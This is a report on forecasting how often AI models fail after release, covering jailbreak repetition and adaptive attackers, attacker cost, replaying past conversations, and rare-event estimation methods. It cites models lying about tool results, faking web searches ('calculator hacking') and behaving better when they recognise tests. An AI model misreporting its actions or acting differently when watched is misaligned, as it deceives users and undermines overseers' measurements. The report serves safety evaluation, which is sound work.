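# Forecasting AI failure rates when some users search for failures

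## How ordinary and searching users produce failure rates

A failure forecast for an AI model is an estimate of how often the model will do something unacceptable once the public is using it. The developer usually makes the forecast from tests before release. A failure is an output that the developer has defined in advance as unacceptable, such as usable instructions for making a poison gas. The failure rate is the number of failures per stated unit of exposure, which may be a query, a session, a user or an hour of effort.

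Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. This difference makes failures hard to forecast, because one too rare to appear in the test can still occur daily after release.

Failure rates are harder to forecast because different groups of users send different queries, so the same model fails at different rates for each group. Ordinary users, who make up most of a model's users, want a letter written or a bug fixed and find its weaknesses only by accident. Searching users look for failures deliberately, some to report them and some to exploit them. When the developer has authorised the search in order to measure or fix weaknesses, it is usually called red-teaming. Searching users often want a jailbreak, an input or method that gets a model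 to do what its safeguards should prevent. Copying users apply a method that a searching user found.

### One model, many failure rates

Two quantities determine how often a model fails per query. One is the query distribution, written q(x) here: the probabilities with which different inputs x reach the model from a given group of users. The other is the elicitation probability p(x), a term from Jones and colleagues for the chance that one fixed query produces the failure when the model answers it once. It is a probability because models normally pick their words with some randomness, so a question that brings a refusal 200 times running may bring an answer on the next try. Jones and colleagues found many queries with elicitation probabilities below 1% but above zero, including jailbreak attempts that looked quite ineffective. Putting the two together gives

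failure rate per query = Σₓ q(x) · p(x)

or, in words: for every possible query, multiply how often people ask it by how often it produces the failure, and add up the results. The users supply q. The model and its safeguards supply p. Retraining the model changes p; a popular forum post about a jailbreak changes q, and the failure rate rises although nobody has touched the model.

Suppose a model fails one time in three on a narrow family of queries and never fails on anything else. Ordinary users send three queries from that family in every 100 million, so their failure rate is 3/100,000,000 × 1/3, or one failure in 100 million queries. Someone who knows about the family and sends only queries from it sees a failure one time in three. At a billion queries a day, ordinary users would produce about ten failures daily, and one person who knows about the family could expect as many from thirty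 queries. If just one query in a million came from such people, the overall failure rate would be about 34 times the ordinary one, so their share of traffic needs a separate estimate.

Measured failure rates change in the same way when the queries change. Refusing a harmless request can count as a failure if the developer defines it as one, and Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports how often Beam, a language model whose weights anyone can download, did this on two sets of queries. The first was 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations that Reflection used as a stand-in for deployment traffic. Beam refused 2.3% of these and steered another 1.1% toward something other than what the user had asked for, a total of 3.4%. The second was a set of harmless requests that human writers had composed around fifteen harm topics, from fraud to biological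 weapons, and Beam failed to comply with 18.5% of them. That rate is about five times as high, and the real gap may be wider because WildChat probably contains a few prompts that Beam was right to refuse.

Changing the source of the queries can even reverse which of two models fails more often, so we can't say which is safer without specifying that source. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, sent 159 harmful requests to GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, with up to 1,000 attempts at each request, and counted the requests that each model answered at least once. With the automated attack program ADV-LLM, GPT-4.1-mini answered 72% of requests and Llama answered 99%. With another program, Jailbreak-R1, GPT-4.1-mini answered 98% and Llama answered 93%. All four figures rely on one automatic grader. ADV-LLM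 had trained on an earlier Llama model of the same size, which may explain its success against Llama.

### Natural usage and adversarial use

In security, a threat model describes who might cause harm, and with what aims and means. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) presents one for applications that run on language models. Its main feature is that it draws attackers and legitimate users from two separate distributions. The paper evaluates a defence by its attacker failure rate, which is the share of attacker sessions that end without an exploit, and its session completion rate, which is the share of ordinary sessions in which the defence blocks nothing. Both measures are necessary because a defence that blocks every input is perfectly secure but makes the application useless.

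The two groups differ in more than the queries they start with:

| | Natural usage | Adversarial use |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | To get a task done; a failure is a nuisance, or passes unnoticed | To produce the failure, for a report or for gain |
| Feedback | The user may rephrase after a poor answer, in order to finish the task | Each refusal or partial answer guides the next attempt |
| Persistence | Ends when the task is done or the user gives up on it | Continues until success, or until the search costs more than the prize |
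| Budget | A few queries per task, none of them spent on finding failures | Hours, money and spare accounts, sometimes thousands of automated attempts |
| Worth of one success | Usually nothing to the user | Possibly the whole prize, and open to reuse, sharing or sale |
| After a fix | Behaviour stays as it was | The search moves elsewhere |

The last row is easy to underrate. Suppose the invented model had ten weak spots instead of one, each receiving the same small number of ordinary queries. Repairing one would permanently cut the ordinary failure rate by a tenth. For a person who had been exploiting the repaired spot, the rate would drop from one in three to zero, then return to one in three once that person found one of the other nine. A developer who measured the benefit of the repair the next morning would greatly overestimate how much of it would last.

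Adversaries also vary widely, so forecasting with the right-hand column requires numbers for each type. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) gives some for a "novice actor" with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. An effort counts as a misuse attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The paper represents persistence as a distribution over how much time different novices would be willing to spend. Its hypothetical developer bans suspicious accounts and retrains its safeguards on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours, so the novice's budget has to cover replacing banned accounts and methods that stop working. Forecasts for a well-funded team of specialists would need different numbers.

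### Repeating, adapting and copying

In the crudest kind of search, a person, or more likely a script, repeatedly sends the same query or random variants of it, checking only whether each answer is a failure. If each attempt independently elicits a failure with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 1%, the chance is 63% after 100 attempts.

The standard measure of how often blind repetition succeeds is the attack success rate at N (ASR@N), the share of forbidden requests that the model answers at least once within N attempts each. Feng and colleagues compared two attack methods on GPT-4.1-mini and found that the one with the lower success rate after one attempt had the higher rate after fifteen. Comparing success rates without accounting for the number of attempts can therefore lead to the wrong ranking of attacks or defences.

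Users can find failures without any ingenuity by repeating the same request. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a model received 50 forbidden requests, in their original wording, 100 times each. Manual inspection suggested that it had complied at least once with about 42% of them. Three automatic evaluation procedures gave figures of 50%, 80% and 100%, so the measured failure rate also depends on the grader.

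A user who only repeats attempts keeps drawing from the same query distribution, so forecasters can extrapolate from a small test to many more attempts, sometimes with extreme-value methods, the statistics of rare maxima. Jones and colleagues forecast this way, assuming that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that adversaries do not adapt.

An adaptive user chooses each attempt based on how the model or its safeguards responded to earlier ones. The query distribution therefore shifts during the session, and if the user is skilled, it shifts toward queries that are more likely to cause failures. In the sum above, q then depends on earlier responses, so the probability of sending a given query on the tenth attempt depends on the previous nine answers. A fixed list of test queries cannot capture this dependence.

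Reflection tested thirteen models with and without an opponent that adapts, in simulated tasks where the model could use tools. In the fixed version, each model continued a prewritten scenario from the point where an unsafe action was the next step. In the adapting version, another AI model played a malicious user for up to fifteen turns and changed its requests in response to the replies. Kimi K2.6 took no unsafe action in the fixed scenarios but complied with the harmful goal in 23.3% of the adapting ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly worse on the fixed test, at 0.3%, but considerably better on the adapting one, at 13.7%. The difference on the fixed test is too small to rank the two models, because the test had 110 scenarios with three repetitions each, and 0.3% of 330 answers is one answer. Part of the increase between the two tests comes from scoring, since the adapting version could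 count a practical step toward the harmful goal as a failure even if the model later refused.

Copying takes the least effort. The copying user skips the search and draws queries from a distribution concentrated on a known weakness, like the person in the invented example who gets a failure one time in three. A copied method is more useful when it works on more requests. A universal jailbreak is one method that works on most forbidden requests in a domain. Clymer and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which the procedure must be automatic or trivial for a human to carry out, and must turn any question into an input that gets the same response as unrestricted access would.

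When users copy a method that someone else found for making an AI fail, the resulting failures come in clusters. Ten thousand failures in a week may be ten thousand separate accidents or one method used by ten thousand people, and the forecast for the next week depends on which it is. If one method caused them, a single fix could prevent nearly all such failures.

### Choosing the unit of exposure

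Developers count queries in their logs, so failures per query is the easiest rate to report, and it is often a sensible one for ordinary use. It works less well when failures depend on each other, as they do within a conversation.

Suppose two customer-service systems each handle a million queries, in 50,000 sessions of twenty queries. System A fails 1,000 times, with ten failures in each of 100 sessions that went wrong early. System B fails 500 times, once each in 500 different sessions. A's failure rate per query is twice B's (0.1% against 0.05%), but B's failure rate per session is five times A's (1% against 0.2%). A company that pays for each wrong answer should prefer B, and one that loses a customer after any bad session should prefer A.

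Sessions are also a useful unit for studying attackers, because a session can include the feedback that an adaptive user relies on. Pfister and colleagues therefore score whole sessions. They also measure attacks per exploit, the number of attempts a successful attacker needs. When each session has only one attempt, their attacker failure rate is one minus the ordinary attack success rate.

In most logs, a user is an account, but the actor behind it, a person or group, may hold twenty accounts. If causing serious harm requires collecting answers to many related questions, a forecast per account will understate what one determined actor can gather.

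Attempts and costs can also put two systems in opposite orders. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) gives a formula for the number of independent attempts needed to reach a chance s of at least one success, when each attempt succeeds with probability p:

n = log(1 − s) / log(1 − p), rounded up

An attacker who wants a 95% chance of breaking a system needs 29 attempts if each has a 10% chance of success and 149 if each has a 2% chance, about five times as many. But if an attempt on the 2% system costs a tenth as much, perhaps because its developer sells access cheaply, the attacker's total cost is 0.514 times that for the 10% system, so the system that fails less often is cheaper to break. If an attempt on the 2% system costs 1.6 times as much, the total cost is 8.2 times as large. The work applies these ratios to the cost of succeeding at a task with one AI system or another, but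 the arithmetic is the same for an attacker choosing between two targets.

Two other proposals include effort in the measure. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) objects that the usual success rate counts every success equally, whether it took one query or the entire query budget, and replaces it with a score that shrinks with the square of the number of extra steps. This score is convenient for ranking attacks, but it combines how often failures occur with how many steps they take, so frequent failures that take many steps can get the same score as rare ones that take few.

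*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) uses dollars, which are easier to interpret. It estimates how much an attacker can expect to spend before finding a universal jailbreak. This is roughly the price per attempt, times the number of candidate methods tried before one succeeds, times the number of attempts spent on each candidate. It calculates the cost for a budget-conscious attacker, who screens each candidate on a small sample before paying for a full test, and for a blind attacker, who pays for the full test every time. So the dollar figure, too, depends on both the model and the method of attack.

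The unit of a failure rate should depend on the decision it will inform. A support team that has to answer complaints needs failures per day, which it can calculate from failures per query and the number of queries per day. Someone judging whether safeguards would deter a novice with two weeks to spare needs to know how many hours of searching it takes to find a failure.

### From expected use to attacker effort

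Software engineers faced much of this problem long before language models. Any program of realistic size accepts far more combinations of inputs than anyone could test. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, proposed a statistical way around this. Their central tool was the operational profile, a list of the inputs a program will receive in use and their relative frequencies. Musa (1999) later illustrated it with a telephone product, whose profile might include answered voice calls without a pager (18% of operations), unanswered voice calls without a pager (17%), and fax calls (15%).

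The operational profile is q in the formula above. Testers who choose cases in proportion to it sample inputs as users will, so the failures they count estimate the whole sum directly, and they don't need to know p for each input. Musa and Ackerman measured failures per hour of execution time, the time the processor spends running the program, because a program can't fail unless it is running. In their worked case, the testers had seen 98 failures in about 11 hours of execution while correcting faults as they went. The statistical model's estimate of the current rate was about 0.85 failures per hour, with 95% confidence that it was no more than 1.467. The release target was 0.05.

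Testers could even depart from the profile on purpose, by skipping repetitions unlikely to reveal anything new, as long as they corrected for it afterwards. In the worked case the correction factor was two, so the failure rate in the field should be half the rate in the test. This all requires a good profile, which engineers did not always have. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) describes a large industrial system whose reliability in beta testing, the trial use before full release, differed from what the developers had expected, and attributes this to a difference in operational profile.

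Could the same mathematics measure security? Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, thought it might, with two large reservations. One concerned time. A system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach, and those years reveal nothing about how well it would resist. They therefore proposed to put the attacker's effort where reliability engineers put time. If E is the effort required for the next breach, then

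R(e) = P(E > e)

is the probability that the system withstands an effort of e. Effort here is a broad notion that takes in money, hours, skill and experience, including whatever the attacker learned by practising on some other system. An owner who wants to know the chance of a breach within a year needs a second ingredient, the amount of effort that attackers will spend in that year. Littlewood and colleagues left that ingredient aside. They regarded resistance to a given effort as a property of the system, and the supply of effort as a property of its surroundings.

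Their other reservation was that attackers change the operational profile. Attackers drop a line of attack once it seems exhausted, and they invent attacks that neither they nor the owner had imagined at the start, so inputs that began with a probability of practically zero become likely. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that security never offers the fixed profile that reliability measurement depends on.

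The chance of success per further hour of effort therefore need not stay constant. An attacker who tries the most promising ideas first should find each later hour less productive, while one who learns from failed attempts should find it more productive. These effects might roughly cancel, leaving the simple constant-rate model usable, but the 1993 paper presents this only as a possibility for experiments to check. It also expresses doubt about the model's implication that a thousand attackers spending an hour each are equivalent to one attacker spending a thousand hours. It leaves open whether R(e) always falls to zero, since some systems might withstand unlimited effort.

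Measuring effort became a research problem in itself. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995), in *Towards operational measures of computer security*, ran two experiments on how to measure the effort put into attacks and the reward gained from them. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* lists what the effort variable would have to cover: education, skill, experience, resources, processor time, time online and hours of human work. There is no obvious way to convert quantities as different as a year's experience and a night of computing into a common unit.

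Clymer and colleagues avoid this problem by considering one type of attacker and measuring effort in time. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents a path to harm. Red-team members then try to get the model to answer the requests despite the safeguards, and a grader scores each answer from 0 (no help at all) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). Each member's work yields a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent. The developer only simulates bans during this main test. It tells red-team members when they would have been banned and adds to their recorded time, using a separate team's estimate of how long it takes to get around a ban. The developer then combines the curves, extends them into a trend, and compares the result with the time that novices would be willing to spend. This comparison depends on how well a red-team member's hour matches a novice's,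 so as part of the safety case the developer has to defend the claim that red-team members are on average more competent than the novices they represent.

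## Forecasting the failure rate in ordinary use

Musa and Ackerman's testers had to draw up an operational profile before they could sample from it. A chatbot developer already has something close to one in the conversations people had with its previous model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses these conversations to forecast failure rates. The method, Deployment Simulation, replays old conversations with a new model and counts the failures.

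### Replaying old conversations

The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message.
2. The candidate model, the one awaiting release, writes a reply to that message in place of the old model's reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
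4. For each kind of failure on the list, an AI grader with fixed instructions decides whether each reply fails. The number of failures divided by the number of replies is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders score real conversations with the new model, so that the developer can compare the forecast with the outcome.

If the graders find 12 failures in 100,000 new replies, the forecast is 12 per 100,000. In the formula from the previous section, the old conversations supply the query distribution q and the candidate model supplies p. This method works without anyone guessing which queries are dangerous, provided the sample is large enough and next month's users behave like last month's.

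Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of failure, from hateful content to false claims of having finished a task. The forecasts cover only part of the traffic, because the data left out temporary chats, Enterprise accounts, conversations with attached files, users who had not agreed to let OpenAI improve its models with their data, and queries that other companies' programs send through the API.

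The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so they made the second set without knowing the outcomes.

### How close the forecasts came

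Before releasing a model, a developer will want to know whether a given failure will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their method, Deployment Simulation, with Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among failures whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time and Challenging Prompts 54%.

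Those percentages stand for 12 and 7 correct answers out of 13, pooled over three releases and limited to disallowed content such as hate or extremism. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties. The prompts about extremism produced no failures in any model, so they could not show a change in either direction. When smaller changes are included, Deployment Simulation still leads, but by a narrower margin of 20 to 16 out of 27.

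Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median multiplicative error of 1.5, which means that for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were much larger. These are five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 from Williams and colleagues, in failures per 100,000 replies:

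| Failure | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for this failure was too low by a factor of 21. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail this way as often as GPT-5.2 would have given an estimate that was off by a factor of about three.

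Williams and colleagues predicted that their method would be more accurate than assuming that nothing changes, but the data did not support this. On a score that measures how probable each forecast made the observed counts, their method did better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. It had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Developers most want to get those categories right, but nobody knows before release which ones they will be.

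The large errors could have come from differences between GPT-5.4's users and GPT-5.2's, or from differences between the simulation and the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which removes any difference between users. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging, since engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict people. However, the result covers only one change of model, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would work after a sudden jump in what models can do.

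Simulation is hardest when the model acts through tools, because a reply may depend on files or websites that have since changed. For coding agents, OpenAI uses a second AI model to imitate the tools' responses. When this second model had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and records of past tool responses, another model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

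Another advantage of replayed conversations is that models are less likely to recognise them as tests. Models often recognise purpose-built tests and may behave better than usual when they do. When made to judge whether conversations were tests, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations.

### Public conversations as a substitute

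Only the developer has access to its private traffic, but an outside auditor could replay WildChat, the collection that Reflection used. WildChat holds a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its makers gave users free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish the anonymised transcripts.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three models. Forecasts based on these replays had an average multiplicative error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would fail less often in a category 63.9% of the time. An auditor could use them to tell common failures from rare ones, but should not rely on them for a close comparison between two models.

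Errors were also much larger than average for some kinds of failure. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, singled out six kinds connected with tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tool results, and found errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat is of little help in predicting these failures because about two thirds of the conversations they sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Auditors also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which matters for failures that depend on intent. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for such categories from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold.

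### When the count is zero

The smaller the true rate, the more replies it takes to see a single failure. OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at about one failure in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of catching it.

A count of zero still carries information. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent replies is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives

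r ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After zero failures in 100,000 replies, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 100,000, by what statisticians call the rule of three. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. A model that answers a billion queries a day could still fail about 30,000 times a day without exceeding that bound. To lower the bound to one in 100 million, a developer would need 300 million replies without a failure.

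The bound also holds only if the grader catches every failure. If it catches half, the bound doubles to 6 in 100,000. Ruling out unknown kinds of failure is even harder, because an audit may miss something that happens only once. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 replies, they could rule out new kinds more common than about 2.9 in 100,000. The rule of three alone would have given a limit nearly seven times lower.

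For their point forecasts, Williams and colleagues add 0.5 to each failure count and 1 to the number of replies. Zero failures in 100,000 replies becomes about 0.5 in 100,000, which avoids forecasting a rate of zero just because the sample contained no failures. This is a reasonable single estimate, but the upper bound is better for anyone who needs a safety margin.

### Making rare failures common, then correcting for it

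Importance sampling makes better use of a limited number of samples. The forecaster draws them from a substitute source in which failures are common, then gives each failure less weight to correct for the difference. Musa and Ackerman's correction for skipped repetitions used a similar idea.

Suppose the substitute is a version of the model with weakened safeguards. Let M(y) be the probability that the original model gives answer y, and S(y) the probability that the substitute does. Both are computable, because a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that it writes. After n answers from the substitute, the estimated failure probability is

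(1/n) · Σᵢ f(yᵢ) · M(yᵢ)/S(yᵢ)

where f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If 50 of 100 answers are failures, and each is 5,000 times as likely from the substitute as from the original, the estimate is 50/5,000 divided by 100, or one in 10,000. Plain counting would need tens of thousands of answers to get near that figure.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, extended this problem to language models, using very small ones with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often random input would make a model choose one particular token as the next. The inputs came from eight artificial sources, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of computer code. The true probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and Wu and Hilton found them by running about 4.3 billion inputs per source. Each estimation method could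 run the model only about 65,000 times.

Two of the methods used importance sampling and changed the inputs to make the target token more likely. One adjusted each position in the input separately. The other took a random walk through possible inputs, so it could find combinations of tokens that matter only together, and it did better on the larger models. Both beat the two methods that extrapolated from the model's internals.

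In Wu and Hilton's experiments, the model always chose its top-scoring token, so only the input was random. Several groups have since studied how the answer varies when the query is fixed, which amounts to estimating the elicitation probability p(x).

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) built its substitutes by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, which pushed the model towards harmful answers. Its estimates matched those from plain counting with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around one in 10,000. The paper also found that innocent rewording of a query could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the probability when the next user phrases the request differently.

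Importance sampling gives the correct probability on average, but a forecaster usually has only one run, and its estimate can be badly wrong if the substitute model fails in different ways from the original. Suppose half of the original model's failures are harmful instructions inside a story, and the substitute almost never writes stories. Most runs would then give about half the true probability. Occasionally a run would include such a story, which would receive an enormous weight and make the estimate far too high.

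Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, address this by retraining a copy of the model to make the rare event more likely. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original when the weights become too uneven. They tested over 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For the rarest group, below one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain counting, with the compute for training included. The researchers chose events such as a certain token appearing in the answer because they could verify the true probabilities. Even so, on the small model GPT-2, 5% of runs gave estimates for such events that were off by a factor of about 16 or more.

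A more cautious method uses the original model instead of a substitute. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) have the model write many answers in parallel and pause it at intervals. At each pause, they copy partial answers that seem to be heading towards a failure, drop some of the others, and adjust the weights so that the total probability stays the same. Poor guesses about where an answer is heading make the estimate less precise, but it is still correct on average. For a toxic story with a probability of about one in 80,000, the best versions were about twice as efficient as plain counting, while a version with a worse way of guessing was less efficient than plain counting.

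The gap between 800 and two is partly due to how rare the events are. Plain counting is still practical at one in 80,000 but hopeless at one in a billion, so there is far more to gain with rarer events. Liu and colleagues' method also lets a developer regrade old answers after widening its definition of failure, because all the answers come from the original model. In one test with a much wider definition, reused samples from two methods that steer towards the original definition gave errors of around 60%, while most versions of the new method stayed below 3%.

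In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used a technique from statistical physics to find very hard-to-read text from a model that writes children's stories. They repeatedly cut a story off at some point, let the model write a new ending, and favoured versions that were harder to read. According to the paper's lay summary, 8 million generations reached stories with an estimated probability of one in a hundred trillion, which nobody can check by counting. Some of the estimates for the rarest stories shifted by nearly their own size when the researchers doubled the length of the run, so they trust only the order of magnitude. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the same approach found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

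### Extrapolating from the model's internals

All these sampling methods have to produce at least one failure, which can be impossible even when the probability of failure is easy to work out. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody could find an input that gives a chosen code, but we can calculate the probability of getting that code by treating the codes as random.

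Activation extrapolation is appealing because activations, the numbers a model computes on its way to an output, can show that a failure was close even when it didn't happen. Wu and Hilton's better version split each recorded activation into two parts and recombined every first part with every second part. This turned some 65,000 real activations into about 4 billion artificial ones, some of which could produce rare outputs. This version assumes that the two parts vary independently, and its estimate is biased when they don't.

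Wu and Hilton ranked this method below importance sampling, but the ranking depends on how one scores mistakes. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested the same small models and found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton's score is undefined at zero, so they had adjusted all estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, but a forecaster wouldn't know those probabilities. A zero from importance sampling is also worse than a zero from plain counting, because the search may have missed the inputs that produce the token, so the rule of three doesn't apply.

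Parulekar and Liu propose reaching the rare event in stages, using activations instead of text. If one case in ten passes each stage, only one in a billion passes nine, yet each stage is common enough to measure. Their method usually did better than the recombination method when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate. That bias might suit a developer worried about catastrophe, but not one with a small team to investigate alarms.

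In logit path extrapolation, the forecaster mixes the logits of the original model with those of a less safe version. Logits are the scores a model gives to each possible next token. The forecaster measures the failure rate at several mixtures where failures are common, then extends the trend to the original model alone. If the rate is one in 10 when the original contributes half of the mixture and one in 100 when it contributes three quarters, a straight line on a logarithmic scale gives one in 1,000 for the original. However, the line may not stay straight. Another weakness, shared with importance sampling, is that failures the less safe version rarely produces have little effect on the trend.

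To forecast a rate for ordinary use, a developer could apply any of the fixed-query methods to a random sample of real queries and average the results. This would catch failures that many queries can produce with a tiny probability, but miss failures confined to rare queries, like the invented family in the previous section that makes up three of every 100 million queries. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions of their method could deliberately include more conversations that look risky and then correct for the excess, but this helps only if someone can tell which conversations look risky. Extreme-value methods, which extrapolate from the worst queries in a sample to the worst in a much larger one, are another option.

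### Old attacks and new safeguards

Real traffic includes attacks, so replaying it measures how the new model handles some of them. If a popular jailbreak made up one query in 10,000 last month, a large sample of that month's queries will contain it, and the developer will learn whether it still works. Attacks may account for most of the forecast rate of failures that ordinary users rarely cause.

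But the attackers in those conversations were responding to the old model. Suppose someone was refused four times and succeeded on the fifth message. The replay keeps all five messages and the old model's four refusals, and the new model writes one reply. If a new safeguard blocks the fifth message, the replay counts as a success for the developer. The real attacker would have written a sixth message in response to the new refusal, and no old conversation contains that message. Reflection's tests of Kimi K2.6 showed the same gap between fixed scenarios and an adaptive opponent.

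A replay can also overstate how often the same attack would succeed against the new model from the beginning. If the old model had already partly complied by the fourth message, the new model has to continue a conversation that it might never have allowed to get that far.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that replaying a single reply may miss how users and the model adapt to each other. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts. That is reassuring for ordinary use, but a change in a small group of determined attackers would barely affect an average over all traffic. The sample also excludes attackers who run automated attempts through the API. WildChat is an even poorer guide to determined attackers, since any attacks it contains date from 2023 and 2024 and targeted much older models.

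Wu and Hilton warn, as Littlewood and colleagues did for computer security, that attackers can make a very rare input common. This caution applies to every estimate in this section.

OpenAI therefore presents Deployment Simulation as a complement to red-teaming and other adversarial tests. Comparing the forecast with real outcomes could still miss failures that attackers find later. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues measured the actual rates from day 7 to day 21 after release, so a jailbreak that took attackers a month to find would not have changed the forecast's measured accuracy.

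## Extrapolating from a small test to many more attempts of the same kind

A developer may test a thousand attacks before release and face a million afterwards. If the later attacks come from the same source as the tested ones, a pattern in the test results can extend to the larger number.

Angell and colleagues measured how much a small test can miss. They sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open-weight models. When each model gave one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully and Phi-4 answered 1.0%, so the two looked almost equally safe. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Phi-4 to 27%. The larger test took over three million answers per model, too many to repeat for every new version.

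There are two main ways to forecast the results of many attempts from a small test. Jones and colleagues use a sample of different queries to forecast how dangerous the worst query in a much larger sample will be. Feng and colleagues take a fixed list of forbidden requests and forecast how many the model will answer if an attacker keeps trying each one.

### Forecasting the riskiest query

Jones and colleagues' method starts with the elicitation probability p of every query in the test. Even if no query has produced a failure yet, p is higher for some queries than for others. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest p is roughly the level that one query in 1,000 reaches, and the forecaster wants to estimate the level that one in 100,000 reaches.

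Extending a trend in p itself could give a probability above 1, so the method first converts each p into an elicitation score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Here log is the natural logarithm. The score increases with p, so the queries keep their order, but it has no upper limit. A p of 0.001 gives a score of −1.93, a p of 0.5 gives 0.37, and a p of 0.99 gives 4.60. A forecaster can extend a straight line through the scores to any value, and that value will still convert back to a probability between 0 and 1.

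The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme-value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws follows one of only three types of distribution, whatever the individual draws look like. In the type called Gumbel, the tail thins out at a steady rate: each fixed step up in score makes queries above that score rarer by the same factor. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores

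log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative, because higher scores are rarer.

Extreme-value theory does not determine which of the three types applies to a language model. Jones and colleagues chose Gumbel partly by analogy with training, where a model's prediction error falls along a regular curve as developers use more computing power. Searching more queries for the most effective one is also a kind of optimisation, so it might follow a similar curve. This analogy makes the straight line plausible, but the case for it depends on how well the forecasts perform.

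The forecaster finds a and b by using ordinary least squares to fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test. For a test of 1,000 queries, the forecaster assumes that about 1 query in 1,000 exceeds the highest score and about 10 in 1,000 exceed the tenth highest.

The score ψₙ that one query in n exceeds has S(ψₙ) = 1/n. Putting this into the line gives

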